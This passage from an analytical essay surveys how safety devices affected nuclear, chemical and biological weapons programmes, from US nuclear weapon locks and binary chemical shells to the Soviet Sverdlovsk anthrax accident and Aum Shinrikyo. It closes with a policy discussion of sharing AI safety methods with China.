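| Early 1961 | For allied forces | about 500 | *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* |
| July 1962 (planned) | For allied forces | about 1,580 | *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* |
| 1961 | All in NATO's forces in Europe | about 3,500 (inferred from the 1966 figure) | Unredacted |
| September 1966 | All in NATO's forces in Europe | about 7,000 | Unredacted |
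| 2005 | All American weapons in Europe | about 480, of which 180 for allied aircraft | Kristensen |

The figure for 1966 comes from a *New York Times* headline reporting that McNamara had told allied ministers the number had doubled in five years. Unredacted's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015) treats it as the best approximation because the US government was still refusing to declassify the official count.

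But allied forces were due to have three times as many warheads before any locks were fitted. When Holifield asked about the locks at the May briefing, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, replied that they would not be in place before the shipments went ahead. He argued mainly that the United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles, and would be breaking its word if it withheld the warheads. He admitted that this was "putting the cart before the horse". The military argument was weaker, since American forces outside the alliance's command already covered about 90% of the Soviet targets. Senator Henry Jackson asked why allied aircraft could not carry conventional bombs instead. Bundy answered that unless the alliance held to one nuclear position, it might break up into several national nuclear forces.

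So the prospect of locks, together with other improvements in guarding the weapons, seems to have made officials comfortable with something they already felt bound to do. If Agnew had never thought of the lock, Kennedy would probably still have resumed the shipments, perhaps some months later and with more guards and better radios. He could hardly have refused permanently without causing a crisis in NATO. The doubling of the European stockpile is even weaker evidence, because most of the weapons counted in 1961 must have been for American forces, and the fear was that allies would seize weapons carried on their own aircraft.

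If any part of the deployment depended on the locks, it was probably the part in Turkey. One of Kennedy's conditions in 1962 was that no nuclear weapons go to Turkish strike aircraft for the time being. Kristensen (2005), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, counted 40 American bombs in Turkey for delivery by Turkish aircraft. So at some point the U.S. government lifted a restriction that it had kept while the bombs had no locks. Better locks may have been the reason, but so may a change in relations with Turkey or in the war plans. Kristensen also attributes cuts in the 1970s to fears about security, which the locks evidently had not removed after years in service.

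### Whether to help a rival or a newcomer

A government that has learned to make its nuclear weapons safer has to decide whether to share the methods with other countries. An accident in another country's arsenal could kill people in neighbouring countries or start a war by mistake, which is a good reason to help. But the help may make having the arsenal easier or more attractive.

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, started from a side effect of the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The rules deny would-be nuclear states materials and know-how, so a state that defies them is more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal. The United States can then uphold the rules and hope to persuade the state to give up its weapons, attack to prevent it from getting them, or accept the weapons and help to make them safe.

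In their models, the right choice depends on the United States' attitude to proliferation, the kind of state it faces, and how far that state has got. The United States may be a purist, for whom any spread is unacceptable, or a pragmatist, who can live with some of it. The other state may be large or small, more or less friendly, and more or less willing to run risks. It may have no weapon yet, have one it has not deployed, be deploying its arsenal, or have finished doing so. The stage matters because the options become less promising at different rates. Condemnation and attack are most likely to work before the state has a weapon to give up or fire back. Once it has fully deployed its arsenal, an attack could bring nuclear retaliation, and few governments have ever given up a working arsenal because others disapproved. Assistance becomes more attractive as these alternatives get worse.

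Feaver and Niou use a signalling game to model the case of a small hostile state, with North Korea as their example. Each player knows its own type but must guess the other's from its moves. North Korea would like the United States never to attack, and the United States would like North Korea never to deploy, whatever the other side's type. Each therefore has reason to disguise its type, the United States by seeming readier to attack than it is.

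This makes assistance hard to offer without undermining the earlier stages. The best policy may be to condemn a state until it has deployed its weapons and help it afterwards, but a state that expects the help has less reason to take the condemnation seriously. In a hypothetical example, five states are going to build weapons and each has a 2% chance of a nuclear accident, so the expected number of accidents is 0.1. If American help halves each state's chance but the prospect of help leads a sixth state to build, the expected number still falls, to 0.06. However, the world then has a sixth arsenal that could be used on purpose, which the locks do nothing to prevent. Few governments seem likely to build a bomb because they were promised locks for it, but the recognition that comes with the offer may tempt them, since a country that accepts American help with its warheads has in effect been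 accepted as a nuclear power.

A second worry is that safety devices could change how a state stores its weapons. One simple way to prevent accidents and theft is to store the warheads apart from the missiles, or even in pieces. But assembling them takes time, and a commander who fears a sudden attack would rather have weapons assembled and close at hand. A good lock makes that less frightening. Here, fear of error discourages a state from keeping its weapons ready to use more than from having them, so the hazardous project a lock might enable is a higher state of readiness.

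### The Soviet Union, France, China and Pakistan

The United States shared the idea of its coded weapon locks with the Soviet Union, but not the designs. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at Ann Arbor, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. Kennedy's officials reasoned that the United States was safer if no Soviet officer could start a war on his own. The Soviet Union later had coded locks too, but its leaders may not have needed the American example, because they already trusted their officers so little that they had kept warheads under separate guard. Cooperation went much further after the Soviet collapse, when the United States paid for secure railway wagons and containers, and American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on storing warheads and nuclear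 material.

France received more help, and not only with safety. Under President Nixon, American scientists began to advise French weapons designers, an arrangement Richard Ullman revealed in *Foreign Policy* in 1989. American law restricted what the scientists could say, so they used what officials called negative guidance, in which the French described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The subjects included locks and protection against accidents, but also the design of missiles and smaller warheads. Nixon wanted closer military cooperation with France, an ally with a working arsenal, and did not want to keep that arsenal weak. The case shows how easily talks about safety can turn to performance when the same experts handle both.

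In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes a Chinese request for American help with permissive action links. Agnew, a retired director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982, and his hosts asked him to take the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused because it held that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

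The legal reason is open to doubt. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but a lock is not a weapon. It also forbids helping non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons, but China counted as a nuclear state under the treaty's definition because it had tested a bomb in 1964. The officials may have had a broader worry about secrets and used the treaty as a convenient reason.

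Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited China in 1994. He toured a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". The Chinese side also made some overtures about the safety and security of weapons. The laboratories cooperated mainly on guarding and accounting for nuclear material until 1999, when a congressional inquiry, the Cox committee, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker credits the cooperation with a large improvement in Chinese practice. He helped set it up, so he is not a neutral judge, though he has gone back about forty times to look. Contact is now limited again. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement. In July 2026 it helped organise an unofficial meeting of experts from both countries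 at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened ten years earlier.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might get hold of one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, through training and equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. But the United States did not share its weapon locks. Lawyers again cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their case was stronger this time because Pakistan does not count as a nuclear state under it. Pakistani officers also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

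*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, adds that American policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had greater control over launch, raising the total risk. The American government based its refusal to supply locks on this enabling claim, and it is hard to tell whether it was right. Pakistani officials have since said that they developed code locks of their own, and in 2011 Pakistan tested Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile meant for use near the front against an Indian invasion. If the refusal was supposed to keep Pakistani weapons in storage, it seems to have worked for a few years at most. The push towards readiness came from the threat of India's army, and an American lock would probably have made little difference to it.

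### Simple and complex technology

Politics explains much of this record. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that politics is not a full explanation, because the United States sometimes had good reasons to share but failed to. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and finds that what the United States could share depended on how complex the technology was.

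McNaughton's speech was enough to share the early lock, because a foreign engineer who learned that the Americans had put a combination lock on the arming circuit could build one. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead's electronics, where someone who seizes the weapon cannot easily bypass them. To help another country build one, experts have to discuss how it fits that country's warhead, and much of what they know comes from practice and is not written down. In these discussions, each side risks revealing its designs. Scientists who have worked together for years can learn what is safe to discuss, as Russian and American scientists did. According to Ding, American scientists' relationships with their Chinese and Pakistani counterparts were too weak for this.

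Ding's argument explains the difference between a speech in 1962 and a decade of laboratory visits in the 1990s well, but it explains the Chinese request of 1982 less well. Agnew had run the laboratory that designed many of the warheads, and his hosts trusted him enough to let him into their test tunnels. The plan failed because officials in Washington turned it down before any engineer had tried. There are so few cases, and relations between the governments changed along with relations between the scientists, so it is hard to separate their effects. Ding's argument is best read as adding a second condition to the political one. Transfer requires willing governments, but for a complex device their willingness may not be enough.

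### Sharing AI safety methods with China

RAND's commentary treats the locks as a precedent for AI. It argues that the United States once made a rival's weapons safer in its own interest, and might want to do the same with Chinese AI systems, whose failures could cross borders or set off a military crisis. It also concludes from the nuclear record that experts should get to know one another well before their governments have anything sensitive to share.

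It also raises a serious objection to sharing the methods themselves: many of them can be used to make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique works as well for Communist Party ideology as for American values. A test of a model's hacking ability can be used to train models to hack better. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are no safer but would help Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips. RAND compares such methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can let a driver go faster. China would more readily use better-controlled AI in weapons and other critical systems, where it might still be unreliable enough to cause a catastrophe.

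The first part of the objection is stronger for AI than it was for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. These locks don't increase a warhead's yield or a missile's range, and their only military benefit is that commanders may dare to keep the weapons closer to hand. Training an AI model to follow instructions changes the product itself and is much of the reason people find it useful. In that respect AI is closer to the French case, where people discussed safety and performance in the same conversations.

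RAND concedes that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques before long, though it thinks even a few months' lead could matter. Much of the research is already published, and where the idea is simple, publication serves the same purpose as McNaughton's speech. If Ding is right, the decision whether to share would matter most for methods that need close work on a particular company's best models, which are also the methods a company would be least willing to discuss with a rival.

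RAND prefers cooperation on less technical matters, such as procedures for managing risk, agreement on which capabilities should cause alarm, and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it when the commentary appeared. RAND admits that some of this cooperation could also act as seatbelts and brakes. A company that manages its risks better may be more willing to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, even if nobody has told it anything about how to build one.

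## Binary chemical weapons in the United States

Events in the American chemical weapons programme followed the order that the claim about marginal projects predicts. Two accidents alarmed the public, the government stopped making the weapons, the Army developed a safer design, and production resumed in 1987. But the halt lasted eighteen years, and much besides safety changed in that time.

### Two accidents and a halt

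In March 1968, a nozzle malfunctioned on the tank of an aircraft spraying nerve agent in a test at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Within days, about 6,000 sheep were dead on grazing land some 27 miles away. An *Army Times* article that a senator put into the Congressional Record (1982) still described the cause as unproved, but a report made public in 1998 attributed the deaths to the nerve agent.

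On 8 July 1969 chemical weapons leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule. The leak sickened 24 Americans, according to The Japan Times' *Leak finally led to removal of chemical weapons from Okinawa* (2013). *Operation Red Hat*, a history of the episode, recounts that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, blamed a major who had ordered a crew to sandblast the containers before repainting them. The United States promised to remove the weapons, and in 1971 it shipped more than 13,000 tons to Johnston Atoll in the Pacific.

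The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, gave Japan a different reason for the removal. The Japan Times (2015) describes a cable in which Laird said the United States had sent the weapons to Okinawa in 1962 to deter North Korea, and could remove them because it no longer believed that North Korea had any of its own. Laird had an obvious motive to prefer an explanation that did not involve a leak, but the need for the weapons may really have shrunk.

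Congress responded to the accidents by restricting how the military handled the weapons. A law of November 1969, set out in the United States Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994), barred the military from moving lethal chemical agents to or from an American base, or testing them in the open air, until the defence secretary had found the shipment or test necessary for national security and health officials had reviewed the dangers. Congress had to receive 10 days' notice of a shipment and 30 days' notice of a test. In 1970 Congress extended the rules to disposal, and in January 1971 it forbade the military to bring the Okinawa weapons to the United States.

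These rules did not ban chemical weapons. The president could overrule the health officials, and could suspend the law in a war or national emergency. But the weapons were meant mainly for a war in Europe and most of them were in the United States, so making them harder to move made them less useful.

Production also stopped in 1969, when Nixon announced its end in the November statement in which he renounced biological weapons. *Deterring Chemical War*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported new production, attributes the halt to the Army's wish to calm a public scare about the weapons. Three years later, Hamm (1986) wrote in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, also for the foundation, that the United States had stopped in the hope that the Soviet Union would follow. Both motives may have played a part. The Army also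 lost little at first by stopping, because the country already had about 30,000 tons of chemical agent. So fear of error was one of several reasons to stop, and perhaps not a very hard one to act on.

### A safer weapon without a buyer

A *binary* chemical weapon keeps two components apart until it is fired. Each is much less toxic than the agent they form together, so an accident in a depot or on a train is far less dangerous than one involving an older, *unitary* weapon, which contains the lethal agent from the start. In 1975 the Army asked for money to build a binary plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. Congress refused, and that October it barred production unless the president certified it as essential to the national interest.

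*Non-Nuclear Arms Control*, an essay from the early years of the dispute, observes that binaries worked no better in battle, so the case for them rested on other advantages. Supporters expected the safety features to overcome public opposition to transporting nerve agent and stationing it abroad. In effect, they used the enabling claim as a reason to buy the weapons.

The Reagan administration took up the case for binary weapons in February 1982. The Army told Congress that troops could ship the components without special equipment or safety precautions, and would have more choice of where to store them along the way. It also said a binary shell would weigh 60 pounds in transit, 40% less than the old shell. When *Army Times* asked for the calculation, the Army found that it had left out the weight of the canisters, the fuse and the packaging.

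| | Old shell | Binary shell |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping weight, corrected | 101 pounds | 107 pounds |
| Shipping volume, according to Matthew Meselson | – | more than three times that of the old shell |
| Cost per shell, according to Meselson | $20–30 to make serviceable | at least $550 to buy |
| Duds, according to Saul Hormats | under 1% | 20–30% |
| Duds, according to the Army | over 20% | too few to put a number on |

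Meselson was a Harvard biochemist who had advised several administrations on chemical weapons. Hormats had directed development at the Army's chemical laboratories and had worked on the old shells, so he was partly defending his own designs. After the correction, the Army argued that an aircraft could still carry more binary shells than old ones, because crews could stack the binary shells but safety rules forbade stacking the old ones. If so, the binary shells' safety benefited commanders as well as people living beside the railway.

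The two sides could not settle the dispute over duds because nobody had fired the binary shell with its real contents in the open air. The Army had tested it with harmless substitutes and in the laboratory, but had not applied for permission to test live agent in the open air since Congress imposed rules after Dugway. Fear of an accident had thus made it harder to find out whether the safer weapon would work. In 1974 an Army advisory panel had warned that producing the shell without live tests "severely weakens the deterrent value of the munition".

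### Storage and transport

Supporters had poor evidence for their frequent claim that the old weapons were leaking and falling apart. Hamm called vast quantities of them unsafe to handle and put the usable share at about 10%. But Meselson testified at a May 1982 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Binary Chemical Weapons* (1983), that the Army had classed only 33 of its heavy nerve-agent shells as leaking the previous summer, and that the leaks were tiny. Every batch of nerve agent in the heavy shells was in the Army's top category for serviceability. Some other weapons were obsolete, such as rockets whose launchers the Army had withdrawn, but an artillery shell would not replace those. In July 1983 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed how the Army guarded and maintained the old stockpile, and called its efforts "comprehensive and effective" in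 its report's title.

Meselson went too far in the other direction when he told the senators that storing, making or moving the weapons had never caused a serious accident. He was agreeing with Senator Jake Garn of Utah, whose state held part of the stockpile. Garn's view is especially useful evidence because he wanted binaries yet dismissed the worry about leaks. He wanted to replace the old weapons "not because we can't store it safely" but because they were difficult to transport to a theatre of war. The transport argument therefore had some basis, but the storage argument was largely one of convenience.

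Binary weapons were easy to ship, but a country still had to agree to accept them. The only American chemical weapons in Europe were in West Germany, and in April 1982 the governing party there voted to ask for their removal. Norway and the Netherlands had already ruled out accepting any. Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist who testified beside Meselson, warned that the binary programme might lead to the removal of the weapons already in Europe.

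A design that prevents leaks in a depot did little to answer the European objection, because the Europeans were afraid of what would happen if the shells worked. Meselson estimated that using the 19,000 tons of agent that American commanders reportedly wanted for Europe could expose between 4 million and 40 million people to lethal conditions, assuming the armies spared the big cities. Soldiers would have protective suits, but most civilians would not.

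### The vote of 1985

The House of Representatives refused the money for three years. In 1983 Vice-President George Bush broke a tie in the Senate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*. A compromise that September allowed the Army to build a production base and buy components, but not to assemble any weapons before October 1985. The president also had to certify that the Army would make one old shell useless for every new weapon.

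In June 1985 the House dropped its opposition by 229 votes to 196 (Los Angeles Times, 1985). John Porter, who led the opposition, credited Reagan's "masterful" lobbying and noted that the president had just met 40 House members at the White House (Stars and Stripes, 1985). Members also had a new report from a bipartisan commission on whether to produce binaries, and a list of conditions that made it easier to vote yes.

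U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-145* (1985) contains the final version of those conditions. The administration had to consult its NATO allies and draw up a plan for deploying the weapons in a crisis. Nobody could assemble a complete weapon before October 1987, or at all if the United States had by then joined a verifiable international agreement on such weapons. The president then had to certify that assembly was necessary and that the weapons would meet federal safety requirements, and wait sixty days. In peacetime, the government had to transport the two components separately and store them in different states. Congress also ordered the government to destroy the entire old stockpile by September 1994 and forbade it to acquire any new lethal chemical weapons except binaries.

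The shell's safety cannot explain why this happened in 1985, because the shell was just as safe in 1976, when the Army adopted it as a standard design. If fear of accidents had been the only obstacle, production should have started under President Ford or President Carter.

The Soviet stockpile does not explain the date well either. Hamm put it at ten times the American one, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Ministers Back U.S. Chemical Arms Plan* gives a NATO estimate of 300,000 tons. Meselson told the Senate that nobody knew whether it was larger or smaller than America's, and GAO's *Chemical Warfare* called for more credible information before the country produced binaries. Even a mistaken estimate could have raised the benefit the government expected from the weapons. But the House had heard the argument about the Soviet stockpile every year and rejected it. The commission's report, the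 intensity of the lobbying and the conditions were new in 1985.

It is much harder to imagine Congress paying for new weapons of the old kind. The administration did not ask for them, and the law that released the money for binaries made them illegal. Congress also declared that "modern, safer" binaries should replace the old weapons. The safer design was therefore nearly necessary for new production, but far from sufficient. In terms of the builder's rule, the design had already lowered the expected loss from an accident years earlier, but the project did not go ahead until enough members of Congress also saw a benefit in it.

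### Whether a safer weapon would spread

The critics in *Non-Nuclear Arms Control* feared that a big American purchase would encourage other countries to acquire chemical weapons and spoil the chances of a treaty. Any new American weapon would have set an example, regardless of its safety, but the binary design gives other countries a further reason to acquire chemical weapons. A government without secure depots and trained crews runs a high risk of poisoning its own people with unitary weapons. Binary weapons lower that risk, so more governments might think a chemical arsenal worth having.

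The argument is sound but limited. Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran while Congress debated, and the risk to Iraqi workers had not stopped it. The argument would apply best to a cautious government with a modest interest in the weapons, but no such government is known to have started a programme because of the American design. The administration made the opposite prediction about a treaty, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said that modern weapons would give the United States more bargaining power in the disarmament talks at Geneva.

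### Bigeye

The administration also wanted a binary bomb, the Bigeye, for aircraft to use against distant targets. Like the shell, it was supposed to be safe to store and carry, but it worked badly. GAO's *An Evaluation of DOD's Chemical and Developmental Tests* (May 1986) concluded that the bomb did not meet its technical specifications and was not ready for production. That August, the House voted 210 to 209 to delay binary production for a year, after Porter told members that GAO considered the Bigeye the worst-performing weapon it had ever evaluated (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

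GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1988) also criticised the Pentagon for frequently redefining the standards by which it judged test results. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989), published that August, found that officials had changed requirements and had declared several failures to be "non-tests". If a bomb fails in 5 of 20 trials, its failure rate is 25%, but throwing out three of the failures lowers the rate to 2 in 17, or about 12%. A second GAO report that August, on the operational tests, found that the Bigeye had failed its main criteria for accuracy and overall reliability.

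The bomb's faults were mostly ones that could make it fail to work, and in the 1980s they held the programme back more than leaks did. They did not stop production of the shell, a separate weapon. In May 1987 the House voted 230 to 191 to keep a compromise allowing limited production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. Reagan sent Congress the required certification in October, and workers at Pine Bluff began making the shell on 16 December 1987.

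### The end of production

Production lasted less than three years. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of those they had. The agreement followed the new weapons, as Weinberger had predicted, but relations between the two countries had improved so much by then that it might well have come anyway. The United States never used its binary shells in war, and began dismantling them in 1997.

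The old stockpile was the greater danger to Americans living near the depots, and the 1985 bargain had committed the government to destroying it. Congress at first tied the destruction to the purchase of binary weapons. In 1992, after production had ended, it dropped that condition but still required the stockpile to be destroyed. The Army finished the work in July 2023, almost twenty-nine years after the original deadline.

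## Biological weapons: the American, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon stopped the production of chemical weapons but kept the existing stockpile. In the same statement, he promised to destroy the country's biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops, and to limit future work on them to defence. Nixon's stated reason was fear of error. He said germ warfare "has massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Taken at face value, this implies that the United States might have kept the weapons if it could have predicted and confined their effects.

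### Why Nixon gave them up

Declassified papers show that officials shared the fear but had other reasons too. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, called biological agents both "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable". An uncontrollable weapon may kill people its user meant to spare, which is a reason to fear error, whereas the concern about unreliability is closer to a fear that the weapon won't work.

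The staff also doubted that the weapons had any use. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would already have done the damage. Retaliation with germs would come too late, since the United States would have to recognise the attack, strike back and wait for the enemy to fall ill. The staff knew of no country that considered such weapons important to its security, and they judged the political consequences of keeping a full capability "unacceptable". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

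The programme's political drawbacks had a lot to do with the Vietnam War. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* sets the decision to end the programme in the context of growing criticism, at home and abroad, of the tear gas and defoliants that American forces used there. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, recounts that Defence Secretary Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism. Nixon's science adviser wanted extensive publicity for a decision to stop. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Henry Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could never have achieved it.

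Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in their 2009 case study *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, also stress the nuclear deterrent and the wish to keep biological weapons from spreading. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson argued to Kissinger that biological weapons were cheap and that American research was showing poorer countries how to get a weapon that might kill on a nuclear scale. On this view, the United States was better off if biological weapons stayed unreliable, because a reliable one would help its poorer rivals more than it helped the United States.

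Later evidence supports Meselson's worry. Leitenberg (2014) found in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme, and that the Pentagon had been extremely careless about what it published.

Unpredictability may not have been the main reason Nixon ended the American programme. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker points out that Nixon ended it just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. If doubts about performance had been the main obstacle, the programme should have ended sooner. In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins cannot start an epidemic, so the fear of uncontrollable spread hardly applied to them.

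Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons is some evidence on the other side, because commanders could confine their effects much better than those of biological weapons. But he had a separate reason to keep them. The Soviet Union had a large chemical force, and American retaliation with chemical weapons would have made Soviet troops fight in the same clumsy protective clothing as the Americans.

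Fear of error was probably a sincere reason for the decision as well as a good one to announce. But B in the builder's rule was so close to zero that almost any risk was enough to stop the project. A biological weapon with perfectly predictable effects would still have duplicated the nuclear arsenal and done serious political damage, so a reliability tool would probably not have saved the programme.

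The president's fear also did not stop the CIA from keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of his order. A Senate committee exposed the stock in 1975. According to Wampler, the stock could have sickened or killed millions of people.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession of such weapons, in April 1972. According to Leitenberg, Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme only months earlier, at the end of 1971. The programme had begun in 1928 and came to include 40 to 50 facilities under several ministries and a nominally civilian organisation. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. The treaty did little to prevent cheating, because American and Soviet negotiators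 had deleted a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections from the original British draft.

Soviet leaders had at least as much reason as Nixon to fear uncontrollable consequences. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, so the targets would have been in Europe and China. An epidemic there could have spread to the Soviet Union far more easily than across an ocean to the United States. The Soviet programme nevertheless continued after Nixon ended the American one, which suggests that unpredictability is not enough to stop a programme.

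Rivalry may have made the weapons seem more valuable in Moscow than in Washington. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States still had a secret offensive programme, until officials found out and shut the operation down in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Wampler thinks revelations such as the discovery of the CIA's stockpile probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. These revelations may have helped to keep the programme going, but they came four years too late to explain its expansion.

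### The Sverdlovsk accident

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but it often kills people who inhale it. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports at least 68 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 66 deaths among 96 cases, and witness estimates of about 105 deaths. The true figure may never be known, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

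For more than a decade, the Soviet government said the victims had eaten tainted meat. The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence for an accident, but he was sceptical, and in 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". He could not take a team to the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the compound. Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the escape had caused the outbreak.

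Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979 and later Russia's president, told an interviewer that after the accident Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin said he assumed the military had obeyed, and learned only later that it had moved the laboratories to another region and continued. He had an interest in presenting himself as deceived, but the move is well established. According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, specialists and equipment went from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, between 1984 and 1987. The new plant never went into full production, but its staff developed the Soviet Union's deadliest form of anthrax. If Yeltsin's account is right, the accident frightened a very senior official, but the programme moved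 instead of stopping.

### How secrecy weakens fear of error

The people who could have ended the programme lost very little in the accident. The dead lived some 900 miles from Moscow, newspapers could not blame ministers, and courts could not award damages. Yeltsin promised the victims' families pensions in 1992, but they apparently never received them.

Secrecy, like the liability cap on American reactors, lowers the builder's loss without changing the neighbours' risk. In the earlier hypothetical example, a builder who could hide or shift three-quarters of the loss would be as willing to proceed as one with the safety device.

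Secrecy also keeps leaders from learning how likely accidents are. If they hear only of the accidents that their subordinates fail to conceal, they will underestimate the probability p. Leitenberg writes that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the rest of the leadership, although Gorbachev certainly knew that the illegal programme existed. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the Russian military later hid what was left of the programme from Yeltsin's government. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Sverdlovsk is the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since 1975, though others almost certainly happened.

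Secret projects carry a risk that open ones do not, because an accident may expose them. The Sverdlovsk accident became a major part of the American case that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, and in 1989 the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. But exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it, without success.

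The leaders of the Soviet programme were willing to run it with dangerous equipment and poor maintenance, so fear of error would not have stopped it. The main effect of better equipment would have been to save lives in Sverdlovsk.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Its biological attacks failed, but its nerve agent killed 20 people and made thousands ill in attacks on the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo underground in 1995.

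*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the history of the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Accidents did not deter the members. One fell into a vat of botulinum toxin, a powerful poison, and nearly drowned. Another almost died from the cult's own nerve agent while trying to murder the head of a rival religious group. "It's striking that they kept coming back to this," Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when he presented the study (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, also concluded that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

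Distance from the danger may explain this in the Soviet case, but not in Aum's, because many of the cult's top leaders worked on the weapons themselves and even drove the trucks. They seem to have thought the project worth almost any personal risk because they were devoted to their leader, Shoko Asahara, and to his prophecies. Asahara himself had a poor idea of the odds, because his lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him.

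Fear of the police did stop the cult for a while. Danzig and his co-authors called the police's pursuit "remarkably lax", yet found that occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times, though it resumed them each time. The lasting obstacle to the biological programme was therefore incompetence, and fear of error had little effect.

If fear of accidents holds such groups back, safer equipment could let them go ahead, and governments might have a reason to keep it from them. Safer equipment changes little if the groups are held back by incompetence, but then anything that supplies the missing skill is dangerous. One capable recruit can supply it, so incompetence is a fragile protection. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which one of the chambers eventually turns out to be loaded.

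Aum Shinrikyo is only one case, and probably an unrepresentative one. A group that considered biological weapons and decided they were too dangerous to handle would leave no attack to investigate, so the known cases overrepresent people who were not afraid. Fear of error is most likely to restrain a group with a population of its own to protect, such as a separatist movement that hopes to govern the region where it fights, because an epidemic there would kill its supporters. A cult that expects the world to end does not have this reason for caution.

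### AI that adds skill

AI could help a weapons programme by giving people skills they lack, or by helping people who already have the skills predict what their weapon would do and whom it would reach. A group like Aum needs the first kind of help, while the second might sway a government that has held back for the reason Nixon gave.

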